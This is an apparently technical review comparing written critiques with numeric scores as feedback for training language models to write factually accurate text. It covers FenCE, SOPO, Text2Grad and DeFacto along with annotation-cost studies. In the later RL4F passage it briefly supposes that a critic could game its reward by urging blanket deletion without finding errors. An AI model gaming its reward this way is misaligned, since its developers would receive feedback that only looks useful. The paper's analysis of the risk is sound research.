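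The detector reads the documents and the answer, reasons about them and lists the unsupported passages. Its score is the character-level F1, which combines the share of marked characters that were unsupported with the share of unsupported characters that it marked. If the score is below 0.6, an 80-billion-parameter teacher model may analyse the faulty reasoning and generate a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the detector then tries again.

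SOPO makes the first attempt matter by averaging the scores over all turns, then reducing the result for each extra turn. A detector that scores 0.2 and then 0.8 gets at most 0.5, less than one that scores 0.6 straight away. At test time the detector works alone and has one attempt.

Dong and colleagues also varied the teacher's feedback:

| Feedback during training | F1 on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Analysis and a guiding question | 63.31 |
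| Guiding question only | 62.25 |
| Analysis and question, with the answer revealed | 61.65 |
| Direct feedback, without the answer | 60.81 |
| None (GRPO) | 60.19 |
| Analysis only | 59.49 |

Questions did 2.5 points better than direct feedback, and analysis without a question was no better than having no teacher. Revealing the answer raised the training reward early on but lowered the test result, which suggests the detector had learned to rely on the hints. Dong and colleagues conclude that guiding questions are more effective than passive critiques.

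The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Over ten repeated test runs, SOPO's lead over GRPO was 3.85 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6, but Dong and colleagues tested the same trained models each time and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the lead was only 0.4 points. Differences of one or two points between styles of feedback could easily be due to chance in a single training run.

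The experiment does help rule out an explanation that the puzzle results left open, that SOPO's result comes from copying a larger model alone. Dong and colleagues had the same teacher write out its reasoning on 10,000 examples and fine-tuned the detector to imitate it, but that detector reached only 50.1. SOPO's gains also carried over to LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for judging whether documents support a claim, where its balanced accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for GRPO.

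A detector, though, is always given the source documents and a text that already contains the passages it must find. A model writing a biography from memory has neither. SOPO may be more immediately useful for factual writing as a way to improve the evaluator, since a better detector would give more reliable verdicts to turn into scores or critiques.

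## Using critiques and scores together

Training feedback can help find better answers than the generator usually writes, and it can help decide which answers to reinforce. Critiques are suited to finding better answers because they can contain the correction. Scores are suited to choosing which answers to reinforce, since ranking ten versions of a biography by number is much easier than ranking them by ten paragraphs of comments. Some researchers therefore use critiques to revise answers and scores to choose among them. Revision can produce an answer better than any in the original sample, which scoring alone can't do, and scoring the revisions helps catch those that aren't improvements.

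The closest test of this idea on factual claims is by Xie and colleagues, who built an evaluator called FenCE. In their October 2024 study, they trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current systems. The comparisons are still useful because several keep the generator, prompts and evaluator fixed and vary only how training uses the feedback.

### Training an evaluator to write critiques

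FenCE reads a claim and some source documents, then writes a critique followed by a verdict. Xie and colleagues started from Llama3-8B-chat and trained it on public datasets in which people had judged claims written by models. Those datasets held labels but no critiques, so a larger model, Llama3-70B-chat, supplied them:

1. The larger model reads a claim and its document and writes ten candidate judgements, each with a critique and a verdict.
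2. If a candidate's verdict agrees with the human label, its critique goes into the training data.
3. If none of the ten agrees, the team drops the example.

This left critiques for 77.2% of the examples. The team also searched Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for more documents, and kept them if the larger model's verdict based on them matched the human verdict based on the old ones. One claim in the data gave the actor Chadwick Boseman's birth year as 1977, and the critique pointed out that all four documents gave 1976. Halvik's biography needs the same kind of correction.

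The test was LLM-AggreFact, and the metric was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing therefore scores 50%.

| Evaluator | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-chat, without further training | 66.4 |
| Trained on human labels only | 71.8 |
| Trained on labels and critiques | 73.7 |
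| Trained on labels, critiques and added documents (FenCE) | 74.7 |
| Llama3-70B-chat, which wrote the critiques | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 |

FenCE outperformed the much larger model that wrote its critiques, so it did more than copy that model. The human labels had filtered out many of the larger model's mistakes.

The 1.9-point difference between the second and third rows is not all due to critiques, because dropping examples also removes noisy labels. When the larger model disagrees with a label ten times out of ten, either the model or the label can be wrong. Xie and colleagues suspect that some datasets label a claim as factual when the document supports only part of it. Their evidence is WiCE, a test set in which 54.7% of the examples are partially supported. Training on labels alone slightly lowered accuracy there, from 65.1% to 64.6%, while training on the filtered examples with critiques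 raised it to 71.7%. WiCE is one of ten test sets but accounts for more than a third of the average gain. Training an evaluator on the filtered labels without critiques would have separated the two effects.

Most of the training sets also record only whether a claim is factual, so the filter can't catch a critique that says a claim is contradicted when it is only unverified. That difference matters when someone has to repair the sentence. Xie and colleagues read 45 of the critiques and found 43 accurate. One of the two errors was of this kind.

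### Correcting, deleting and ranking

To train a generator, Xie and colleagues had it write five biographies of each of 400 people. Suppose one is the Halvik biography. Llama3-70B-chat splits the text into claims, and FenCE checks each claim against documents from the three search tools. FenCE marks three claims as supported and flags the medal and the year.

Before repairing a flagged claim, the procedure prompts the generator, without supplying any documents, to label the claim "true", "false" or "unknown". If the label for the year of death is "true" or "false", the procedure assumes that the generator has knowledge of the subject and has it use the critique to correct 1987 to 1978. If the label is "unknown", the procedure deletes the sentence. The generator then continues writing from the repaired passage, so that an early error doesn't lead to later ones.

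This is a crude test of knowledge. The question is about the false claim, so a generator that confidently answers "true" for 1987 passes as knowledgeable. The rule also works badly for the medal. If the generator answers "true", the procedure calls for a correction, but the critique can't supply one because no source mentions any medal. A good generator would still remove the sentence, but another might invent a different prize.

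FenCE then scores all ten versions, five original and five revised, by their share of supported claims. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the generator to imitate the top-scoring versions. DPO then trains it to prefer each of those versions to every lower-scoring one. With the top three as preferred answers, this gives up to 24 pairs per person. A failed revision does little harm because it ranks low. EVER, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, always treats the corrected answer as the better one, even when the correction failed.

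The rule about when to correct an error and when to delete it favours a biography with the right year over one with no year. The ranking doesn't reward such detail, because factual precision ignores omissions.

A more serious weakness is that the same evaluator produces both the critiques and the scores. Like ILF's selection step, the scoring can therefore detect when the generator makes a requested correction badly, but probably not when the critique called for the wrong correction.

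### Why unfamiliar facts are risky

A sentence with the wrong year is deleted rather than corrected, even when the critic has the correct year, because in a series of experiments, training a model on true but unfamiliar facts made it less accurate about other facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S already answered them. They asked the model each question using ten prompts and took 17 answers per prompt. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

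The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Stopping training early, before it had learned many of them, avoided most of the harm. With training data made up entirely of unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% after early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

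$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and $U$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. The harm from learning an unknown fact is therefore slightly larger than the benefit from learning a known one.

Facts don't have to be new to the model to make fine-tuning less effective. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared fine-tuning on the better-known and lesser-known halves of three question sets. Every training answer was correct, but the lesser-known half gave results four to seven points worse.

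They explain this by describing two ways a model can answer a question. When asked when Halvik died, it can follow a stored link from her name to 1978, or it can produce a plausible year without using her name. If the link is weak, training the model to answer "1978" mostly strengthens the second route. Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a one-layer transformer, in which fine-tuning on weakly stored facts shifts attention from the name to the type of question. The correct facts remain in the model's parameters, but the model stops using them. Their theory also predicts that fine-tuning on facts about famous people produces more accurate answers about obscure people than fine-tuning on facts about obscure people does.

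Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later offered a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small Qwen model which country each of a set of made-up places was in. Some of the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had dropped 39 points from its peak with the realistic names, but no more than four with the identifiers. If the model had only learned a habit of guessing, accuracy should have dropped by similar amounts in both cases.

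Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. In their simplified model of memory, the network represents each subject $x$ by a vector $k_x$. Learning a fact about a new subject $j$ changes the score of each possible answer for an old subject $h$ by an amount proportional to

$$\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

which measures how much the two vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. If the same holds for people, teaching a generator about Halvik would put facts about similarly named people most at risk. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

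This interference is largely avoidable. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by about 15 points. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier snapshot's output probabilities reduced the drop to about two points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. (They call this self-distillation, although the snapshot is given no critique or other extra context.) DPO also discourages drift from its reference model, so it may be safer than plain fine-tuning, but Gekhman and colleagues explicitly left DPO for future work.

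All this evidence comes from fine-tuning, mostly on short questions and answers. Training on a biography with one changed sentence may do less damage than training on thousands of isolated facts. The case for deletion in FenCE is therefore plausible, but it needs testing on biographies.

### What each part contributed

Xie and colleagues ran that test on 100 people who were not in the training set. The generator was Llama3-8B-chat, and FenCE supplied the feedback for every trained version below.

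| Training | Correct claims per biography | Errors per biography | Factual precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96 |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scoring answer | 21.19 | 16.47 | 56.26 |
| Critique-guided editing | 20.68 | 14.42 | 58.91 |
| Scores only | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89 |
| Editing and scores | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37 |
| Editing, deletion and scores | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41 |

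Using scores alone gave a result two points better than using critique-guided editing alone, and using both added 3.5 points to the scores-only result. The gains overlap, since they add up to 17.9 points separately but the combination improved on the untrained model by 13.4. Adding edits helped almost entirely by reducing errors, as the number of correct claims hardly changed.

But the combined method also chose from ten versions of each biography, while the scores-only method chose from five. The best of ten is usually better than the best of five, even without repairs. Giving the scores-only method ten original versions to choose from would have made the comparison fairer.

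The experiment also doesn't show that the edits required written critiques. The test biographies were about new people, so what carried over must have been a general habit, not the corrected facts. After training, the generator gave fewer facts about obscure people, gave more about famous ones, and refused more often when the name was rare. Deleting every sentence with a bad verdict might teach the same habit without any critiques. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, or a version in which the generator revised sentences marked wrong without seeing an explanation.

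Deletion itself added one point. The last row is based on about 3,100 claims, so the standard error would be almost 0.9 points even if the claims were independent, and claims about the same person are not. Still, deletion came out ahead whether the method preferred the top one, three or five answers, so the effect is probably real. It is small compared with the losses Gekhman and colleagues measured. One reason may be that the procedure deleted something only if the generator answered "unknown", and models are often overconfident.

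Each additional round of revision made the preferred training answers more accurate, but precision on the test biographies stopped rising after the third round. One would expect this if the generator learns when to withhold a claim and gains little from each extra corrected fact.

It is also unclear how independent the final measurement was. It used the same claim-splitting model and the same three search tools as training, and Xie and colleagues don't name the model that gave the verdicts. If it was FenCE, the trained generators may have partly learned what FenCE accepts, and the methods that used its feedback most heavily would benefit most. The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are reassuring because a different judge model gave the verdicts. The full method improved Llama2-7B-chat by 17.6 points there, four more than the best competing method.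 But that test compared complete methods, so it can't confirm the contributions of editing and scoring.

A more accurate evaluator improved results even when the method stayed the same. Replacing an untrained Llama3-8B-chat evaluator with FenCE improved critique-guided editing by 1.7 points, FactTune's scores-only method by 2.4 and fine-tuning on the best answer by 3.7. Some of FenCE's benefit for training therefore comes from more accurate scores, which its own training on critiques may have helped produce.

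### Turning critiques back into scores

Several later methods for factual text kept the labels and dropped the critiques. *Mask-DPO* uses sentence labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) needs only a binary factuality label for each answer. The method swaps the two answers in a preference pair when the labels show they are in the wrong order, and adds a margin to the DPO objective. The paper reports fewer hallucinations on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

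Critics have meanwhile found work as producers of scores. *IF-CRITIC* (2026) trains a critic on filtered critiques and uses its judgements as rewards, though for following instructions and not for factual accuracy. The most explicit conversion of critiques into numbers is Text2Grad, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, describe as turning written feedback into gradients. It has three stages:

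1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique identifies as good or poor.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns to produce the same critique and lists of phrases.
3. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.

Training then uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. Leaving out that estimate and the penalty for drift, the advantage of token $t$ is

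$$A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount, typically about 0.95. Suppose the critic marks "Orrin Medal" as poor and each word is one token. The word "She", three tokens before "Orrin", then receives 0.95³, or 86%, of that token's penalty. Text2Grad therefore discourages the generator from starting the sentence at all, which purely local credit fails to do. The end of the true sentence about mosses also receives some of the penalty, unless the second network has learned to expect the error that follows.

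Wang and colleagues calculate that a score given 20 tokens before the end has 2.8 times the influence of one given with the last token. This is an advantage over PPO with the same discount, but not over GRPO, which has no such discount.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, from the dataset that Scheurer and colleagues collected for ILF, as well as on programming problems and everyday questions:

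| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs passing all tests (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| PPO with whole-answer scores | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated summary. None of these tests measured factual precision, so they are only indirectly relevant to biographies.

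In the row without reasoning, GPT-4o marked the phrases without first explaining what was right or wrong. On code, this version did worse than the untrained model, which solved 61.1%. Scoring phrases is evidently not enough if the wrong phrases are scored. When the team scored about 70% of a summary's tokens instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, because many of the extra labels were on function words.

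The Text2Grad ablation shows that natural-language explanations help the evaluator decide where to put its scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations are essential to the method, but the generator never receives them. Once the evaluator has marked "1987" with −1, the correct year in the critique has no further effect on training, so "1978, not 1987" leads to the same update as "1979, not 1987". Text2Grad is closer to the fine-grained scores of Wu and colleagues than to ILF or FenCE, which train the generator on answers that include the correction. Wang and colleagues note that Text2Grad does not literally differentiate through text.

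Losing the correction has one advantage. If the critic marks the right phrase but proposes a wrong year, the wrong year can't enter the training data. The marks themselves are fairly unreliable outside code, however. Compared with GPT-4o's labels, the 8-billion-parameter evaluator had these results on poor phrases:

| Task | Share of its −1 tokens that GPT-4o also marked (%) | Share of GPT-4o's −1 tokens that it found (%) |
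|---|---|---|
| Programs | 84 | 71 |
| Summaries | 58 | 43 |
| General questions | 46 | 22 |

Of the three tasks, general questions are the closest to factual writing, and on these the evaluator missed nearly four-fifths of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor. People who reviewed 100 examples per task were more favourable, judging 82% to 94% of the annotations correct. Human critiques of the summaries, converted in the same way, gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.291.

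Omissions are harder to convert because there is no phrase to mark. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", though the critique doesn't describe either as false. Under GPT-4o's instructions for summaries, a phrase counts as poor if more important content could replace it. That is reasonable when a summary has room for only a few points. In a biography, the same rule could penalise the true sentence about Uppsala because the generator left out something else.

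## How critiques are produced and what they cost

ILF hired annotators to write its critiques, while FenCE had a large model write them and used human labels to discard the bad ones. In both cases, the annotator or model has to read and check the answer before writing a critique, and would have to do the same before giving a score. How much more a critique costs than a score therefore depends on how long the checking takes compared with the writing.

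### Six steps for one sentence

DeFacto is a dataset of human critiques of factual errors, which Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, collected through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They started from XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and had a model called PEGASUS write a new summary of each article. One article reported that the BBC had defended a nature programme over a scene in which snakes chase an iguana. According to PEGASUS, the BBC denied having faked the scene "in Planet Earth II". Annotators worked through six steps:

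1. **Detect.** The annotator reads the article and decides whether it supports everything in the summary. It doesn't, because the article never names Planet Earth II.
2. **Categorise.** An error is extrinsic if the summary adds something that isn't in the article, and intrinsic if it misinterprets something that is. The programme's name is an extrinsic error.
3. **Explain.** The annotator wrote, "Planet Earth II was not mentioned in the source text."
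4. **Give evidence.** The annotator picks a sentence from the article, in this case the BBC's statement about the scene.
5. **Instruct.** The annotator fills in a template for removing, adding, replacing, modifying or rewriting something, or for any other change. The instruction here was to remove the information about Planet Earth II.
6. **Edit.** The annotator makes the smallest change that fixes the summary, here deleting the name.

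Step 1 alone would have produced a pass/fail score. Steps 3 to 5 produce the critique.

In one DeFacto example, the annotator deleted the detail that a scene came from Planet Earth II. The detail was true, but it counts as unverified because DeFacto measures whether the article supports a claim. A summariser should learn from such a correction to keep to its source. The correction is less clearly useful for a generator that writes biographies from memory.

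Annotators found errors in 71.1% of the 2,561 summaries. The rate is high partly because about 77% of XSum's own summaries contain unsupported content, and models trained on them learn to produce it too. Extrinsic errors appeared in 58.8% of the summaries and intrinsic errors in 22.0%, and some summaries had both. Annotators tended to remove extrinsic errors and replace intrinsic ones, as with Halvik's medal and year.

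Liu and colleagues paid DeFacto annotators $1.20 to $2.00 per summary at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies 6 to 10 minutes of work. Annotating the whole dataset once at those rates costs about $3,100 to $5,100, or $1.70 to $2.80 for each summary that needed a correction. The human verdicts in FActScore cost 10 to 15 cents per claim, but the jobs differ. Critiques are expensive when a long source yields only one short text to criticise, and a DeFacto annotator reads a whole article to judge one sentence. A FActScore annotator can spread the reading over dozens of claims.

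Suitable annotators were also scarce. Candidates had to complete three trial tasks, which the researchers graded by hand, and relatively few passed. Liu and colleagues describe this recruitment effort as an obstacle to building a larger dataset, and the price per summary does not include it.

Even the annotators who passed often disagreed. Three of them judged each of 100 summaries, and their agreement on whether a summary contained any error was 0.526 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.555 for extrinsic errors but only 0.190 for intrinsic ones. The low agreement on intrinsic errors is a problem for the case for critiques, because the article is most likely to contain the right answer for those errors.

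The annotators' wording varied too. On a word-overlap measure with a maximum of 100, their explanations scored 31, their instructions 51 and their edited summaries 72. The instructions share template phrases and the edited summaries share most of the original sentence, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that people agree more about how to fix an error than about why it is one. For most summaries in the dataset, only one person decided whether there was an error and what to say about it. Having a second person annotate each summary would have roughly doubled the cost.

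### What the human critiques bought

To measure the value of the critiques, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, to correct the flawed summaries, with 701 of them in the training set. They measured factuality mainly with QAFactEval, which generates questions about a summary and checks the answers against the article.

| Version of the summary | QAFactEval | Word overlap with the human edit |
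|---|---|---|
| Original, with errors | 1.837 | 76.0 |
| Edited without a critique | 2.248 | 77.0 |
| Edited with model-written instructions | 2.296 | 75.1 |
| Edited with human explanations | 2.437 | 81.8 |
| Edited with human instructions | 2.470 | 88.7 |
| Edited with both | 2.465 | 89.2 |
| Edited by a person | 2.550 | 100 |

Much of the improvement required no critique. Given only the article and a summary known to be faulty, the editor closed 58% of the gap between the original summaries and the human edits. Adding human instructions raised this to 89%, and adding instructions from a T0pp model trained as a critic raised it to 64%. The model's instructions therefore added about a fifth as much as the human ones.

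Giving the editor both the explanation and the instruction was no better for factuality than giving it the instruction alone. If Liu and colleagues had only wanted to repair summaries, they could have saved money by leaving out the explanations. However, a T0pp model that learned to write an explanation along with its edit scored 2.309, compared with 2.248 for one that learned only to edit. Learning to write instructions lowered the score to 2.108.

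People who reviewed 100 of the model-written instructions judged 39% useful for correcting the error and another 31% partly useful. That is a poor record, but the critic belongs to an early generation of models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the same study, instructions from GPT-4, which had no training for the task, led to summaries that scored 2.604, higher than the human edits.

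On a second automatic measure, DAE, however, summaries edited with GPT-4's instructions scored lower (0.860) than those edited with human instructions (0.904). GPT-4's instructions also led to much heavier rewriting, with word overlap falling to 63.6. GPT-3.5 replied in 23.9% of cases that no editing was needed, even though the prompt stated that the summary contained an error.

### When reading costs more than writing

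Wu and colleagues, whose sentence-level scores outperformed whole-answer preferences, concluded that the more detailed feedback was no more expensive to collect. Each kind took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question.

To give detailed feedback, a worker read one answer, marked its errors, pointed out passages with missing information and wrote a corrected version. To give preferences, a worker read four answers and compared them in all six possible pairs. Detailed feedback took about four times as long per answer, so a project that needed only one comparison per question could have collected preferences more cheaply.

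The two kinds of feedback cost nearly the same per question, however, and the detailed feedback was better value. Each kind of reward model learned from feedback on about 2,800 questions, which would cost about $4,600 at the stated price. The model trained on preferences predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, little better than chance. The model trained to spot factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, although this was a different and more concrete task. Workers also agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better. Because the generator learned from numbers in both cases, this evidence on factual errors supports more detailed feedback, but not necessarily written feedback.

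*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measurement of the time that detailed feedback adds. Annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, optionally added comments, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds when annotators only chose the better answer.

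Making about ten highlights and ticking nearly four reasons for each apparently added only 36 seconds. That is too little time to do all the marking separately, so annotators must have done most of it while reading and thinking, which a plain choice also requires. The list of reasons saved time too. CH-Wang and colleagues created its 39 categories by sorting short explanations that other annotators had written for every highlight in a pilot study. The 455 seconds do not include the time spent on that pilot.

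A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each step produced a preference pair. Two answers yielded 10.4 pairs on average, including the annotator's own choice, so each pair took about 44 seconds of human time instead of 419. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and in their results the kind of pair mattered more than the number. In human comparisons, the model trained on all 1,303 rewriting steps had an Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) of 1634, one trained on only 277 of those steps had 1620, and one trained on 277 ordinary choices had 1465. These ratings reflect general preferences, not factual precision.

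Collecting reasons was far more expensive in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, July 2026), which asked 32 professional annotators to compare two chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The annotators then watched a recording of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud.

| Study and task | Choice (seconds) | Reasons (extra seconds) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues, long answers about a document | 419 | 36 | 9% |
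| He and colleagues, helpfulness | 57 | 275 | 480% |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | 56 | 309 | 549% |

The choices themselves were much quicker here because the conversations were short and the annotators had no source document to consult. That accounts for part of the difference in percentages. The rest is because annotators, to give their reasons, had to return to a decision they had already made and talk through the conversation, the two replies and the final choice. Someone who has just found Halvik's obituary can write "1978, not 1987" in a few seconds, so five minutes is far too high an estimate for a factual correction. ILF's annotators fell in between, at about three minutes per critique.

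He and colleagues used people's reasons for their choices to predict how the same people would judge new replies. Adding the reasons to examples of past choices raised a model's accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness. Adding records of mouse movements and clicks, which cost nothing extra to collect, lowered accuracy.

Factual feedback has a cost that these preference studies mostly lack, which is looking things up. Suppose an answer has $n$ claims, $e$ of them false, and that checking a claim takes $c$ seconds and writing a correction takes $w$ seconds. Then

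$$T_{\text{scores}}=nc,\qquad T_{\text{critiques}}=nc+ew$$

Take a biography with 30 claims and the nine minutes that a professional fact-checker needs for it, so that $c$ is 18 seconds. Assume that a correction takes 20 seconds to write while the evidence is still on the screen:

| False claims | Checking (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Added by writing | Total time per correction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
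| 12 | 540 | 240 | 44% | 65 |
| 3 | 540 | 60 | 11% | 200 |
| 1 | 540 | 20 | 4% | 560 |

The checker has to examine every claim but writes only about the false ones. As generators become more accurate, critiques therefore add less to the cost of scoring, although each error becomes more expensive to find. At the error rates OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on biographies, 30 claims would contain about one error at most. Anyone who already pays people to check every claim from such a generator may as well have them write corrections too.

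### Cheap labels with expensive help

The price of a score also depends on how carefully someone checks it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a very large collection of preference pairs, some of which people verified. They estimate that verifying a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. That is well below the $1.20 to $2.00 for a DeFacto summary, but the annotators had a lot of help.

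Before a person saw a pair of responses, language models described the task, listed the qualities of a good answer and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. For questions with an objective answer, a model often checked each response as well. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, and the team prioritized clear-cut cases. Some of the researchers also annotated pairs without pay, so the cost estimate may be low for anyone who has to hire every annotator.

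In the Skywork study, Liu and colleagues tested how much guidance and research tools for annotators mattered by training a reward model on labels collected in three ways. Its average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw written guidance, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The rules required them to search for fact-checking tasks. The benchmarks cover much more than factuality, but the result suggests that labels made without research often add too little to justify the effort of collecting them.

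The project had models write a guideline for each pair of responses and people correct the guidelines for the verified pairs. It nevertheless trained its reward models only on which response was better, and used the guidelines only to help annotators and to find similar examples. Stanford AI Lab's complaint about discarded reasoning applies here, since training a model on the existing guidelines would have required no further annotation.

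### Models as critics

Most recent training methods rely on models for critiques because people are too slow. The simplest approach is to give a model a list of common error types and ask it to find them. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, add a separate detector, so that the critic doesn't have to decide whether there is an error at all. Their pipeline works on answers based on a document:

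1. A small fact-checking model, MiniCheck, compares each sentence with the document and flags those the document doesn't support.
2. For each flagged sentence, a critic names the faulty phrase, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. A third model reads all the critiques together and edits the answer as little as possible.

GPT-4 can act as the critic directly. To train a cheaper one, Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise faulty answers using the list of error types, then fine-tuned Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the results. They compared the full pipeline with versions that left out the detector or the critic. The figures are the share of interview summaries that became more factually consistent:

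| Pipeline | Fine-tuned Llama 3 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Editor only | 11 | 13 |
| Critic and editor | 1 | 25 |
| Detector and editor | 9 | 19 |
| Detector, critic and editor | 17 | 21 |

More than half of the summaries had no error to fix, which limits how high these figures can go. The small critic was nearly useless without a detector, probably because it had to recognise correct sentences as well as faulty ones and usually saw nothing wrong. With a detector, its critiques nearly doubled the share of improved summaries. Once GPT-4 had either a detector or critiques, adding the other helped little. These results concern factual consistency with a document at hand, so they are weak evidence of how well a critic would find errors in a biography written from memory.

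The critic trains only on faulty sentences, so if the detector flags a correct one, the critic will probably report a nonexistent error and propose a harmful correction, which is the pipeline's typical mistake. If the detector misses an error, the critic produces no critique.

Fact-checking articles are another possible source of critiques, and journalists have already done the expensive research. An article typically quotes a claim, gives a verdict and presents the evidence, so a model would only have to condense it. The evidence may include interviews and records that an automatic critic would never find. But journalists choose claims that are controversial or widely shared, so a critic trained on their articles would see few mundane errors, such as a wrong year in a botanist's obituary. Condensing an article can also remove a qualification that the verdict depends on.

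Developers can also combine several models in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. In the Skywork study, Liu and colleagues had each model judge a pair repeatedly, took its most consistent answer and then merged the answers of different models. They compared this and other ways of labelling with their human-verified labels:

| Who judged the pair | Agreement on objective questions (%) | Agreement on subjective questions (%) |
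|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without model assistance | 81 | 76 |
| Models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93 | 84 |

The comparison favours combinations of people and models, because the reference labels came from people who had used models. Still, models alone did worst, and filtering training data with their merged judgements improved a reward model by only 0.1 points. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but keeps the ones the models share. If every model has read the same web page that wrongly gives 1987 as the year of Halvik's death, adding more models won't correct the date.

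Critiques are harder to merge than votes. Suppose one model's critique gives 1978 as the year Halvik died, another's gives 1979, and a third's flags only the medal. Keeping every point catches the most errors but also keeps every false alarm. Keeping only points that appear in several critiques would drop the one about the medal. A further model therefore has to match up the points, resolve contradictions and grade what remains. It needs the obituary to do this properly, because without evidence it may choose the most convincing wording.

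Grading critiques by their similarity to a human critique is also unreliable. In the DeFacto study, reviewers judged 39% of the model-written instructions useful but only 24% equivalent to the human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because an error often has more than one acceptable fix. A strict comparison with the human critique would therefore reject some good critiques.

A developer can train a critic by rewarding it according to the revisions its critiques produce. Akyürek and colleagues (2023) did this in *RL4F*, short for reinforcement learning for feedback. A small critic reads a draft by GPT-3 and writes a critique, GPT-3 revises the draft, and the critic's reward depends on how closely the revision matches a reference. Training changes only the critic's parameters. On planning, summarisation and alphabetical sorting, this method improved text similarity by up to 10% in relative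 terms over other ways of generating critiques. Similarity to a reference doesn't measure factual precision, so the gain may not carry over to factual claims.

This reward measures whether the revision is good, but not whether the critique is true. With factual precision as the reward, a critic could learn to write "remove every detail you are unsure of" about every biography, which might make the revisions more precise without identifying any errors. A critic could also give a false reason that happens to prompt a useful edit. Training also requires a lot of computation, because the developer must generate and score a revision for every critique the critic produces.

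### Comparing critiques and scores at equal cost

Most comparisons give each method the same number of examples or training steps, which hides differences in how much annotator time each method takes. When annotator time is fixed, collecting critiques means collecting fewer scores. In 100 hours, annotators for CH-Wang and colleagues could make about 860 plain choices or 790 choices with highlighted reasons. Annotators for He and colleagues could make about 6,300 plain choices or 1,000 with spoken reasons. To justify the extra time, a choice with reasons must be as useful for training as 1.1 plain choices in the first study and about six in the second.

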